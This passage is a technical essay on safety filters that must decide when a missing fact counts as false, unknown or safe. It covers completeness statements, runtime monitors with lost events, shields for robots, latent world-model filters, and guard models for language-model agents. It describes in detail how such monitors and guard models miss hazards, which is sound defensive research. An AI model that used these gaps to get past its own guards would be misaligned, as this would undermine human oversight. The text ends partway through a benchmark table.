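The program also contains a cautious prohibition, `¬cross ← not ¬train`, which forbids crossing unless the driver has established that there is no train. When the driver wears glasses and sees no train, the glasses rule establishes this and defeats the prohibition. The prohibition stands if the driver sees a train, which removes the assumption "not train", or takes off the glasses, which makes the glasses rule inapplicable.

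For the corridor, a designer might write:

```
¬occupied(C) ← not occupied(C), full_view(C),
               self_test_passed(C), all_reports_received(C)
```

Each condition covers a different reason why a report may be missing. The view may not include the whole corridor, the camera may be faulty, or the network may have lost its report of a person. Without the last condition, losing the message "C is occupied" would turn a denial into a permission even if the camera worked perfectly.

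The guard needs separate evidence that each of these conditions holds. If a programmer writes `not camera_fault` in place of `self_test_passed`, a camera that has lost power and reports nothing satisfies the condition, so the guard again reads a missing fact as false. The tests from the previous section help to choose the conditions, because the relevant miss rate is the one measured while those conditions hold. If cameras miss people in smoke, the rule needs a condition about smoke, particularly in a fire-suppression system.

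The conditions must also specify when the observation was made. Slota and colleagues recommend deleting "train" after a train has passed. In a program with the glasses rule, this makes "not train" true, and the program immediately infers that the track is clear. Their advice works only if the condition requires a new look at the track since the last train passed.

### Completeness statements and how they lapse

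Local closure depends on a completeness statement, which specifies what a record covers, much as competence conditions specify what a sensor can detect. Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld developed this idea, which they called local closed-world information, for a software agent that worked in the UNIX operating system and on the Internet. Suppose a user asked the agent to send documents to someone called Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, and the agent had a record of one Mitchell there. It could not conclude that there was only one, so it queried the university's directory. It then recorded the names it found and noted that its list of Mitchells at the university was complete.

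Suppose a welding robot may work in store room 2 only if the room contains no solvents. An inspector checks every container at nine o'clock, lists the solvents and signs a statement:

complete( solvent(x) ∧ in(x, room 2) )

The guard may now conclude that a container is not a solvent in room 2 if the list does not show that it is one. The statement covers only the solvents in room 2. It doesn't mean that the inspector listed every container there, since she may have left out the water. But if a record lists every container in the room and correctly gives the contents of each, it also identifies all the solvents.

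The list can stop being complete without any entry becoming false:

| What happens after nine o'clock | Is the solvent list still complete? |
|---|---|
| A worker brings in a drum of acetone and adds it to the list | Yes |
| A worker takes away a listed solvent and tells nobody | Yes, but it has an outdated entry, which blocks welding unnecessarily |
| An unlabelled drum arrives | No |
| Someone enters the room and nobody records what they brought | No |
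| The company adds a chemical to its definition of "solvent" | No, until someone checks for that chemical |
| The inspector checks every container again | Yes |

When the unlabelled drum arrives, the guard should delete the completeness statement and keep the list. The list still includes every solvent the inspector found, but the guard can no longer treat unlisted solvents as absent. The statement also needs an expiry time, because the guard will not detect some events, such as a visit that nobody recorded.

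*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) gives a method for drawing such conclusions and updating them as the world changes. The method is sound but incomplete, which suits a guard because a missed inference leaves a fact unknown and requires an extra check, whereas an unsound one could permit welding next to a solvent. Its conclusions can still be wrong if a completeness statement is false, for example because an inspector skipped a shelf.

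Database researchers have applied the same idea to queries that combine several lists. Suppose the store has a complete list of solvents and a complete list of containers with broken seals. A query for solvents with broken seals then returns a complete answer, and an empty result means there are none. If the list of broken seals is not known to be complete, an empty result doesn't show that there are none, unless the solvent list is empty. Researchers call an answer *certain* if it would appear in every complete database that fits the incomplete one. A guard that permits welding only when "no solvent in room 2" is certain meets the definition of a sound guard given earlier.

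### The case for closing the world

The closed-world assumption shortens rule sets as well as records. Reiter gives a toy scene with a table, three cubes and two pyramids. Under the assumption, five facts about which object supports which are enough to answer questions about the scene. Without it, the program also needs eight facts about what does *not* support what, and seven general negative facts, such as that no object supports itself. A shorter rule set is easier to review, which is a safety benefit.

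As Reiter pointed out, the negative rules are still useful for checking new data. In the scene, one cube rests on another. If someone enters that the upper cube supports the lower one, only a negative rule can expose the error. A team that deletes such rules because its queries never use them loses this check.

A second advantage is that a finite record such as a timetable gives a yes or no answer to every basic question, so the guard can always reach a decision. Richer languages don't guarantee this. Reiter noted that for arithmetic, no general procedure can establish that a statement is unprovable, so a program may never find out whether a default applies.

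The strongest argument for reading some missing facts as false is that a program that never does so may be unable to act. In Reiter's example, a program that must prove that a bird called Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other flightless bird before concluding that she flies can never reach that conclusion from the fact that she is a bird. A guard that must disprove every conceivable hazard has the same problem. People normally act on incomplete knowledge, and Reiter suspected that they usually reason by default. On the Internet, a planner without any closure could search indefinitely for relevant files or people.

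### The open-world reply

Defenders of open-world reasoning argue that an agent can act without assuming that everything it cannot find is false. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, consider the open-world assumption generally necessary in most realistic robotics applications, and offer a tractable method for treating missing facts as false in the specific areas where that is justified. Babaian and Schmolze (2006), in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, describe a restricted language in which a planner can draw every valid conclusion efficiently, even when it doesn't know which objects exist.

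An agent can also gather missing facts before it decides. De Giacomo and Levesque's *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* shows that a fast procedure, normally correct only for closed-world records, also works in an open world if sensors supply the missing facts at the right time. The robot does not need to know about every room in the building, as long as it learns what is in room 2 before it starts welding there.

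These results largely answer the objection about the amount of computation required, at least for restricted languages. They do less to reduce the human work, because somebody still has to install the sensors, inspect the store room and keep the completeness statements up to date. That work can make an agent more efficient. Etzioni and his colleagues' agent performed substantially better once it kept track of where its information was complete, because it stopped searching for things it already knew. However, those experiments measured a planner's efficiency, and a planner's wrong guess usually leads only to a detour.

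The open-world reply is more persuasive when applied to a guard. A guard checks actions that a planner has already proposed, so it needs to establish only the few facts that each action's safety depends on. The planner can keep using defaults for everything else.

### A test for each predicate

Before closing a predicate, a designer should be able to answer three questions:

- **Who guarantees completeness?** Name the person, process or device that puts every true case into the record, and explain how it would find one. "The database" is not an answer.
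- **Over what scope?** State the places, objects and kinds of hazard that the guarantee covers, along with any exceptions, such as a locked cabinet.
- **Until when?** Give an expiry time and list the events that end the guarantee sooner.

| Predicate | Who guarantees completeness | Scope | Until when | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service has approval | The release office, since an approval exists only once it is entered | Services in the company's register | The register becomes unavailable | Close |
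| Solvent in room 2 | The inspector who checked every container | Room 2, except the locked cabinet | The next unrecorded entry, or the end of the day | Close locally |
| Person in corridor C | Cameras with a full view and a recent self-test | Corridor C, in air free of smoke | Half a second after the last image | Close while the conditions hold |
| Valve A is open | Nobody, since the flow meter covers both valves together | None | Never valid | Leave open |
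| Service has an incident note | Nobody, since engineers write notes when they have time | None | Never valid | Leave open |

If any of the three questions has no answer, the predicate stays open. A team with hundreds of predicates can start with those whose absence leads the filter to permit an action, such as "solvent in room 2".

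## Building filters that permit only on evidence of safety

Some facts will still be unknown when the filter has to decide, even after the designer has chosen which predicates to close. A sound guard needs no special rule for these facts, because it permits an action only if that action is acceptable in every situation that could have produced the evidence.

### Computing the most permissive sound guard

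A guard that refuses everything is sound, so a designer wants the sound guard that permits the most. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* proves that there is one and shows how to compute it:

1. List every situation in which the system might propose the action.
2. For each situation, work out what the guard would observe and whether the action would be acceptable.
3. Group the situations that produce the same observation.
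4. Permit the action on an observation only if it is acceptable in every situation in that group.

If *R* is the list of situations, obs(*w*) is what the guard observes in situation *w*, and A(*w*) means that the action is acceptable there, the rule is:

permit on *o* ⇔ A(*w*) holds for every *w* in *R* with obs(*w*) = *o*

A filter that controls the release of carbon dioxide into corridor C could use a camera that reports only whether it can see the whole floor. A person in the corridor would hide part of the floor, and so would smoke.

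| Situation | Camera's report | Is a release acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor, clear air | Whole floor visible | Yes |
| Person, clear air | Floor partly hidden | No |
| Empty corridor, smoke | Floor partly hidden | Yes |
| Person, smoke | Floor partly hidden | No |

Only one situation produces the report "whole floor visible", and a release is acceptable there, so the guard permits it. Three situations produce "floor partly hidden", and a release would be dangerous in two of them, so the guard refuses. A filter that permitted the release whenever it detected no people could expose a person hidden in the smoke to the gas.

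The guard also refuses when the corridor is smoky and empty, which is when the gas would be most useful. No guard that relies on this camera alone can avoid this refusal without also endangering someone. The paper proves that a guard can permit every acceptable action and no others if and only if situations that need different decisions never produce the same observation. Further analysis of the camera's output therefore can't help, but a sensor that detects people through smoke could.

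In the paper's example, an agent helps a user called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks a draft of the form, and then Oma edits it, but nothing records the edit. The service that checks readiness returns the same answer for both drafts, so a guard that relies on it has to accept both or reject both. Adding a second service that detects edits solves the problem. With many services to choose from, finding the smallest adequate set is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Checking a particular set is easier, because the designer only has to compare each acceptable situation with each unacceptable one.

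Now suppose the camera's picture can freeze. This adds a fifth situation, in which the picture froze while the corridor was empty and a person has since walked in. The report is "whole floor visible", but a release would be dangerous. With this situation on the list, the guard can no longer permit a release on that report, which was the only one that allowed it. If the designer leaves the situation off, the guard permits the release whenever the floor looks clear, even if the picture is an hour old. The calculation is correct for the four listed situations, but the guard is unsound in a real corridor where the picture can freeze.

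The designer can restore the permission by adding evidence. For example, a clock on the corridor wall would show an old time in a frozen picture, so the guard could tell it from a live one.

The formula also makes the guard permit the release if the camera returns an error code that no listed situation produces. The group for that code is empty, so "acceptable in every situation in the group" is vacuously true. The programmer has to add a rule that refuses the release whenever no listed situation produces the observation.

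Any reason the guard gives for a refusal must also hold in every situation in the group. When part of the floor is hidden, the guard can report that it could not confirm the corridor was clear, but not that somebody is there.

### Monitors with a third verdict

The table covers a single moment, but many requirements concern a whole run of a system, such as "release no gas before the evacuation alarm has sounded". In runtime verification, a monitor checks a running system against requirements like this one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave such monitors three verdicts:

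- **True:** every possible continuation of the run satisfies the requirement.
- **False:** no possible continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive:** some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

If the gas release comes before the alarm, the verdict is false whatever happens next. If the alarm comes first, the verdict is true, even if a release follows. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues argue that using only true and false is misleading, because it doesn't distinguish a requirement that the run has satisfied for good from one that it could still violate.

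A guard can't always wait for a verdict of "true". A system might break the requirement "never release gas into an occupied corridor" tomorrow, however long it has behaved well, so the verdict stays inconclusive unless it becomes false. In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, Fischer (2025) addresses this problem by replacing fixed verdicts with predictions and a confidence score. The predictions eventually become correct and stay correct, but the guard has to decide before the gas is released, when the prediction may still be wrong.

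The guard can instead check whether the proposed action would break the requirement. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that this approach works for requirements whose violations always happen at a definite point in the run, if the guard can recognise that point. Such a guard never has to block an action that complies. It can't enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" in the same way. The guard can't undo a completed payment, and if it blocks a payment, it may block one that a confirmation would have followed.

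Ray's proof assumes that the guard receives correct answers to its questions about the facts. In practice, some of the answers are missing.

### Lost events and silent sources

The monitor described by Bauer and colleagues observes everything that has happened so far, so its "inconclusive" verdict expresses uncertainty only about the future. A filter also needs a verdict for cases where it has missed some earlier events.

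*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) describes a monitor that handles lost events by tracking every state the system could be in. In the paper's example, a program goes through a list one item at a time and must not read the next item after something has changed the list. Suppose the monitor sees the program start and then misses one event, which was either a read or a change. The monitor then tracks both possibilities, that the list has changed and that it hasn't.

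If the program now tries to read another item, the read would be a violation in one case and harmless in the other. The monitor of Kushwaha and colleagues reports a violation only when every possibility is a violation, so it reports nothing here. This is sensible for finding software bugs, where false alarms waste programmers' time. A guard needs to permit the read only if no possibility leads to a violation. It would block this read, and the program could start again from the top of the list, which is safe in both cases.

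A monitor can still reach some verdicts when events are missing. If it misses two events and then records a change followed by a read, the program has broken the rule whatever the missing events were. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) presents a method that carries gaps through later calculations as unknown values and still gives sound verdicts. For example, if a monitor records a tank at 85°C and then loses ten readings, it can still report that the tank has exceeded its limit of 80°C. If the highest recorded temperature was 70°C, it can't determine whether the tank has stayed below the limit.

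It also helps to know whether waiting could provide the missing evidence. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a monitor that cannot observe certain events. The monitor returns "unknown" if later events might allow it to determine whether the run satisfies the requirement, and "undefined" if no later events could. A filter could wait after "unknown", but after "undefined" it needs another source of evidence.

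All these methods are easier to use when the monitor can detect that it has missed something. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study monitors that combine reports from several machines when an attacker can delay or suppress the reports but can't forge them. Suppose one pump can add acid to a tank and another can add bleach, and the mixture gives off poisonous gas. The monitor has a report that the bleach pump ran but no report from the acid pump. Either the acid pump did not run, or it ran and its report went missing.

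The monitor has the same information in both cases. If it must report by a deadline whether the tank is dangerous, and may not answer "unknown", it will be wrong in one of them. Kekatos and colleagues prove that this holds for any requirement that depends in this way on evidence from at least two machines, if messages can take arbitrarily long. A monitor that is always right and on time must therefore sometimes answer "unknown".

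Their solution treats good and bad news differently. Reports that both pumps ran prove that the tank is dangerous, even if other reports are missing. A verdict of "no danger" requires complete evidence, so the monitor changes it to "unknown" whenever it can't account for all the reports. To make this possible, each machine numbers its events and regularly sends a status message with the number of its latest event:

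| What arrives from the acid pump | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Events 1, 2 and 4 | Event 3 happened, but its report is missing |
| Events 1 to 4, then nothing | There may have been a fifth event |
| Events 1 to 4, and a status message: "latest event 4, at 14:05" | The record is complete up to 14:05 |
| No status message by the time it was due | The pump may be out of contact |

Only the third row supports a verdict of "no danger", and only up to 14:05. Numbering reveals a gap between two events but not the loss of the last one, so the status message is necessary. One status message per machine in each reporting period is enough, however many events there are. The monitor also needs notice when a machine joins the system, because complete records from two pumps don't show whether a third is safe.

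Kekatos and colleagues tested their design on a robot swarm while interfering with its messages. The design never gave an all-clear based on supposedly complete evidence when a violation had occurred, while a simpler coordinator did so three times. The design's guarantee depends on the machines reporting their own events accurately, so it would not have helped at Fort Totten, where the equipment produced a false "clear" signal.

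### Shields that track every possible state

A shield is a filter that checks the actions of a controller, often a learned one, and blocks those that could lead to an unsafe state. According to Ray, shields normally require a simplified model of the system and a reliable test of which states are unsafe. If the controller can observe only part of the state, the shield can keep a list of every state that fits the observations so far. After each action, it replaces each state on the list with the states the action could have led to, then removes those the next observation rules out.

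For example, a robot might be in a row of five cells, with a wall beyond cell 1 and a stairwell in cell 5. It has no camera, and the shield can establish only that the robot is in cell 3 or cell 4. If the controller proposes a move to the right, the shield blocks it, even if cell 3 is far more likely, because the robot would fall if it were in cell 4. A move to the left is safe from both cells and leaves the robot in cell 2 or 3. After two more moves to the left, it must be in cell 1, because the wall stops it there. The shield can then permit three moves to the right. The shield has determined the robot's position by permitting only moves that were safe from every cell the robot might have been in.

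A shield must check more than one step ahead. Suppose a cart that cannot stop is crossing a narrow bridge and must steer away from whichever edge it is at. If the available information doesn't show which edge that is, no single action is safe in both cases. The shield has to prevent this situation earlier, for example by keeping the cart off the bridge in fog. A list of possible states therefore counts as safe only if some action is safe in every state on it and always leads to another safe list.

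The number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of states, and 20 states give 2²⁰ − 1, or just over a million. Designers can save memory by merging lists, as long as the merged list contains every state from the originals. Leaving out unlikely states would also save memory but would bring back the problem of the frozen camera.

Almost any sensor can, with some tiny probability, produce almost any reading, so a shield that allowed for every conceivable sensor error would never rule out a state. Designers therefore have to choose which errors to treat as impossible, and the shield's guarantee holds only as long as those errors do not happen.

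### Unseen space and unidentified objects

For robots and vehicles, the most important unknown is often whether something is in the way. A laser scanner shows that the space a beam crosses is empty and that the point where it bounces back is occupied, but it gives no evidence about the space behind that point. A filter that stores only the obstacles cannot distinguish empty space from unseen space. A beam that never returns is also ambiguous, because it may have hit nothing or hit a surface that reflected too little light.

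A filter that requires evidence of safety treats unseen space as possibly occupied. A car can still keep moving at a corner, but it must go slowly enough to stop before it hits whatever might come round.

Suppose a car approaches a blind bend in a narrow lane and can see *d* metres ahead. It travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a*. A hidden road user may be coming towards it at a speed of up to *u*. Before the car stops, it covers *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, and the other road user covers *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*). The car can stop in time if:

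*vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*) ≤ *d*

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the highest safe speeds are:

| Visible distance | If a stationary object may be hidden | If a cyclist may be approaching at 18 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 6 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 31 km/h |

If the filter treated the unseen part of the lane as empty, it might let the car drive at 50 km/h. With 10 metres visible, the car would then still be going about 45 km/h when it hit a stationary object just out of sight.

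The result depends heavily on which hidden road users the designer considers possible. A motorcycle approaching at 72 km/h would cover 10 metres during the car's reaction time alone. If the designer allowed for one, a car that could see only 10 metres could not move. Designers therefore have to exclude some behaviour, for example by assuming a maximum speed for other road users. They should record the assumption so that reviewers can challenge it. The formula also doesn't prevent a cyclist from riding into a stopped car.

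A filter can also use earlier observations, but they become less useful with time. If a robot saw two seconds ago that an area was empty, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second could since have moved three metres into it. The robot can still treat the part more than three metres from any unseen space as clear. The same method would have shown that the pedestrian the Cruise taxi lost track of must still be close to the car.

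A filter can handle objects of unknown class in a similar way. It treats anything solid as an obstacle and works out where the object could go under every class that fits the evidence. Uber's software used only the current class to predict Elaine Herzberg's movement. A filter that kept "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" as possibilities would have had to allow for a bicycle crossing the road, which would have given the car reason to slow down. Classification can still justify driving through a cloud of steam, but only if the filter has evidence that the object is steam. The drawback is that the car sometimes brakes for something harmless.

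### Learned filters and what their models leave out

In the examples so far, a designer chose the quantities that the filter uses, such as positions and speeds. Some newer robot filters learn their own description of a scene from camera images. A world model compresses each image into a set of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A classifier then labels the predicted states as safe or unsafe.

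The main objection to filters that permit only on evidence of safety is that they can account for uncertainty only about things their models represent. If a model includes temperature but has no accurate reading, the filter can allow for a range of values. If the model does not include temperature, the filter cannot register any uncertainty about it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calls these cases known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and tests both with a real robot arm.

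In their first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The controller left the pan there, and the filter was supposed to lift it before the wax went above 72°C. One filter learned from colour images alone, and the other also learned from infrared images, which show heat. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of its 20.

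On average, the camera-only filter intervened at a lower temperature than the filter with infrared, but its emergency action usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded sequence, its model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Without temperature data, the model had probably not learned that lifting the pan was safer than leaving it. Missing evidence can therefore affect how a filter intervenes as well as whether it does.

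The second experiment tested whether a model could predict a hazard it would recognise on sight. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A camera can detect the rice once it spills, but not while it is in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only the camera put the probability of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake only once.

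#### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect such gaps before a robot goes into use, Kim and colleagues estimated how much an observation *X* reduces uncertainty about the safety label *Y*, which is either "safe" or "unsafe":

share of uncertainty removed = (H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty (entropy) before the observation, and H(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains after it. The result is 0 if the observation provides no information about safety and 1 if it removes all uncertainty about it.

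| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.22 | 87% |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.80 | 97% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.96 | 99% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 84% |

The colour camera's 87% accuracy could overstate how well it judges the wax. If 87% of the images in a test were safe, a classifier that always answered "safe" would be just as accurate, but it would remove no uncertainty.

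The measure has two limits. First, it covers only the present, so the colour camera scores 0.96 for rice even though it can't show whether a spill is coming. The researchers therefore also had the models predict 16 steps ahead. The overall scores for rice were almost the same with and without touch, but when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. Second, the researchers calculated the measure from the model's latent state, so a low value may mean either that the camera did not capture the information or that the model discarded it.

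#### Two remedies

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The training did not add information to the colour images, and the share of uncertainty removed stayed low, at 0.15. The filter had learned to lift the pan but not exactly when, so it intervened earlier than the filter with infrared and at more variable temperatures.

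For the rice, they kept the same models and changed only the predicted spill probability at which the filter blocks a movement. They set this threshold by conformal calibration, which uses known failures. They collected the models' predictions for 50 movements that had caused spills and aimed for a miss rate of 12%. With 50 examples, this puts the threshold at about the sixth-lowest prediction. If a new spill resembles the recorded ones, its prediction is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the sixth-lowest is at most 6 in 51, or just under 12%.

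The threshold came out at 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. The researchers then tested each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Filter | Full bottle: pours allowed | Empty bottle: pours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target miss rate. The camera-only filter did so by blocking most pours whether or not the bottle was full, since it could hardly distinguish the two cases. Neither filter is a reliable safeguard, because each let through about one spill in seven.

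These remedies only partly answer the objection. The first requires someone to know that temperature matters and to record it during training. The second requires less understanding, because 50 recorded spills can make a filter more cautious even if nobody knows why its model underestimated them. But a type of failure that has never happened can't influence the threshold.

Designers can also rely less on the model. A thermostat that turns the hotplate off at a set temperature works even if the robot's model contains nothing about heat. Restricting the robot to tasks and conditions its developers have tested keeps it away from many situations its model may not represent. These measures still depend on somebody having thought of the hazard or tested for it, and no filter can require evidence about a danger that is missing from its model, its tests and its designers' list of situations.

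### How cautious a filter has to be

The camera-only filter for rice blocked 82% of harmless pours. Some of these false blocks were unavoidable, given what the camera could see. Ray proves that for any given information and miss rate, no rule or combination of rules can push the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum. More information can lower this minimum, but doesn't always. The result applies only to a single decision, and only if the filter's own blocks don't change the information it receives.

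Mootz, Amani and Akhavian introduced a way to measure this for learned filters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They sort recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in situations with similar latent states. A filter that makes one decision per cell and lets no recorded hazard through must refuse every action in any cell that contains a hazard, including the safe ones. The share of safe actions that fall in such cells, which they call the overlap, is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that the filter can refuse.

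Suppose 100 safe actions and 10 hazards fall into three cells. The first has 60 safe actions and no hazards, the second has 30 and one, and the third has 10 and nine. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the safe actions share a cell with at least one hazard. If the designer accepted the single hazard in the second cell, the filter would have to refuse only 10% of safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a controller had to steer a ball to a goal past a block whose position changed each time. Only the camera images showed the block. The first design added a classifier to an ordinary world model. The second also used the safety labels to train the world model itself. The third kept the ordinary world model for planning but gave the filter its own encoder (a network that compresses images), trained only on the safety labels. They calibrated all three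 filters to miss about 2% of hazards.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Safety labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap because they tolerated some misses and could make different decisions within a cell. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without any filter.

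The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The ordinary world model put both scenes of every pair in the same cell, even though the block was visible in the images. The separate encoder did this for only 9% of pairs. A second encoder could therefore recover information that the world model had discarded, but no encoder can recover information that the camera never captured.

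The filter on the ordinary world model met its target of missing about 2% of hazards overall, but it missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The overall miss rate hid this higher rate, as in the earlier example of pedestrians away from crossings.

The results come from one simulated maze, and the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions, which may differ from those a planner proposes. With the separate encoder's filter, 6% of runs ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two designs and 37% with no filter.

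## Guarding language-model agents that work from incomplete records

The robot filter that monitored the wax through a colour camera never received the temperature. A filter for a software agent can also lack facts. It has to judge an action from the text of the user's request, the agent's proposed tool call and perhaps some records.

### How a guard model arrives at "safe"

Many developers give this job to a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for one widely used guard, lists 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. A check works like this:

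1. The developer's program puts the category list and the conversation into a prompt.
2. The prompt asks for a verdict on the last message and requires the first line to read "safe" or "unsafe".
3. The guard generates that line and, for an unsafe message, the codes of the violated categories.
4. The program allows or blocks the message.

The Llama Guard template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* allows only two answers, "safe" and "unsafe". Developers can also use a score. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card for an earlier version, describes taking the probability of the guard's first token as the "unsafe" score and comparing it with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.45 and 0.01 both become "safe". The wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *Llama Guard* has a flaw also seen in the audit of rule sets, because it accepts any text unless the guard's output contains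 "unsafe".

Meta publishes the share of hazards that Llama Guard 4 catches on an in-house test set, and its false-alarm rate. With the formula for the odds after silence, these figures show how much a "safe" verdict is worth:

| What the guard checks | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Share of the prior odds that remains after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Text in seven other languages | 57% | 3% | 59% |
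| A prompt with one image | 59% | 9% | 65% |
| A prompt with several images | 39% | 9% | 43% |

For English text, "safe" cuts the odds of a listed hazard to about a third. The figures do not cover hazards outside the list.

### Hazards that are not on the list

Suppose an agent asks to deploy Service F, whose record contains nothing about incident notes. The guard should answer "safe" because the request is not violent, hateful or fraudulent. But that answer means only that the text fits none of the 14 categories. A program that deploys the service because of it is wrongly treating it as a general clearance.

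Developers can write their own categories into the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models go further and classify text under any written policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies at once, in which the larger model gave the right label under every policy for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. This measure is demanding because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning from a policy is too slow to apply to everything on a large platform. The company uses faster classifiers to choose what its internal version of the model examines, so that version cannot catch hazards the classifiers miss.

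There is some evidence that guards recognise hazards they were not trained on. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a guard classified prompts on four randomly chosen risk topics well, even though its training data left those topics out. *ProGuard* (2025) reports less encouraging results from a test that removed half the categories from several hazard lists and checked whether models could tell when unsafe content no longer fitted any category. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force such content into one of the remaining categories.

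The two results are compatible because a guard may correctly flag a text as harmful even when it forces the text into the wrong category of harm. This helps when the wording reveals the danger, but "deploy Service F" reads the same whether or not the service has an unresolved incident.

### Facts that the guard does not have

Even some listed hazards depend on facts outside the text. Llama Guard 4's defamation category covers statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, but the guard cannot determine from the text alone whether a statement is false. Meta warns that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these hazards matter most.

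Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can have all the facts it needs, because they become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before the robot sets off, a guard can check the plan against the user's intent and the care home's rules. It needs current information about the building to discover that a clinical procedure has closed Room 15. It can check whether the robot is moving safely only while the robot moves. They concede that one component could cover all three, but it would have to run three separate checks. This is a position paper without an experiment, but it is easy to accept its practical point that approving a plan does not amount to approving a tool call made later.

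Guards built for agents usually receive more context than the conversation alone, but they may still have no way to report that a fact is missing. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that operate a computer receives the user's instruction, the current screen state and the proposed action. It must label the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe, even if the setting that would determine the right label is on another screen.

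*StepGuard* (2026) breaks down the errors of a guard that inspects each tool call. Three categories each made up 17.5% of the hazards the guard missed: authorisation or privacy boundaries, what a tool does, and risks that built up over several steps. To judge such calls, a guard may need information about who approved them, how the tool works or what the agent did earlier.

A guard that inspects proposed actions also cannot flag a necessary action that the agent omits. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "remember me" option to a web application for managing backups. Its tests passed and no single step was forbidden, but it never wrote the check that makes the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working.

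Such omissions are common. Among runs in which the model GLM-5.3 produced working code on a security benchmark, 57% left out a required safety step and 30% contained a forbidden action, according to labels assigned by another language model. Feng and colleagues then gave 14 models 240 complete runs, half of which lacked at least one required step. The best model found 49% of the missing steps, and none matched the experts' list exactly more than 10% of the time. A guard trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 58% of the missing steps. With its help, an agent completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%.

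### ClosureBench: applying a stated rule about missing facts

A guard that has the relevant record must still decide whether a missing entry means "false" or "unknown". ClosureBench, the source of the Service F example, tests whether language models can make this distinction when the prompt states the rule.

Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios in eight fields, including hospital access, procurement and robot operations. Each scenario appears with the same facts and rules under the open-world assumption, the closed-world assumption and local closure, which makes 960 test items. The prompt lists the predicates that count as complete, and the model answers true, false or unknown. The right answer changes with the assumption in 192 scenarios. The other 128 are controls, in which the record proves or explicitly contradicts the statement, so the assumption makes no difference.

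The controls can inflate a model's overall score. A model that called every missing fact unknown, whatever the prompt, would get 70% of the items right. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the 192 scenarios a model got right under all three assumptions, where the same model would score zero. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Right under all three assumptions | Local closure, fact should be false | Local closure, fact should be unknown |
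|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% |
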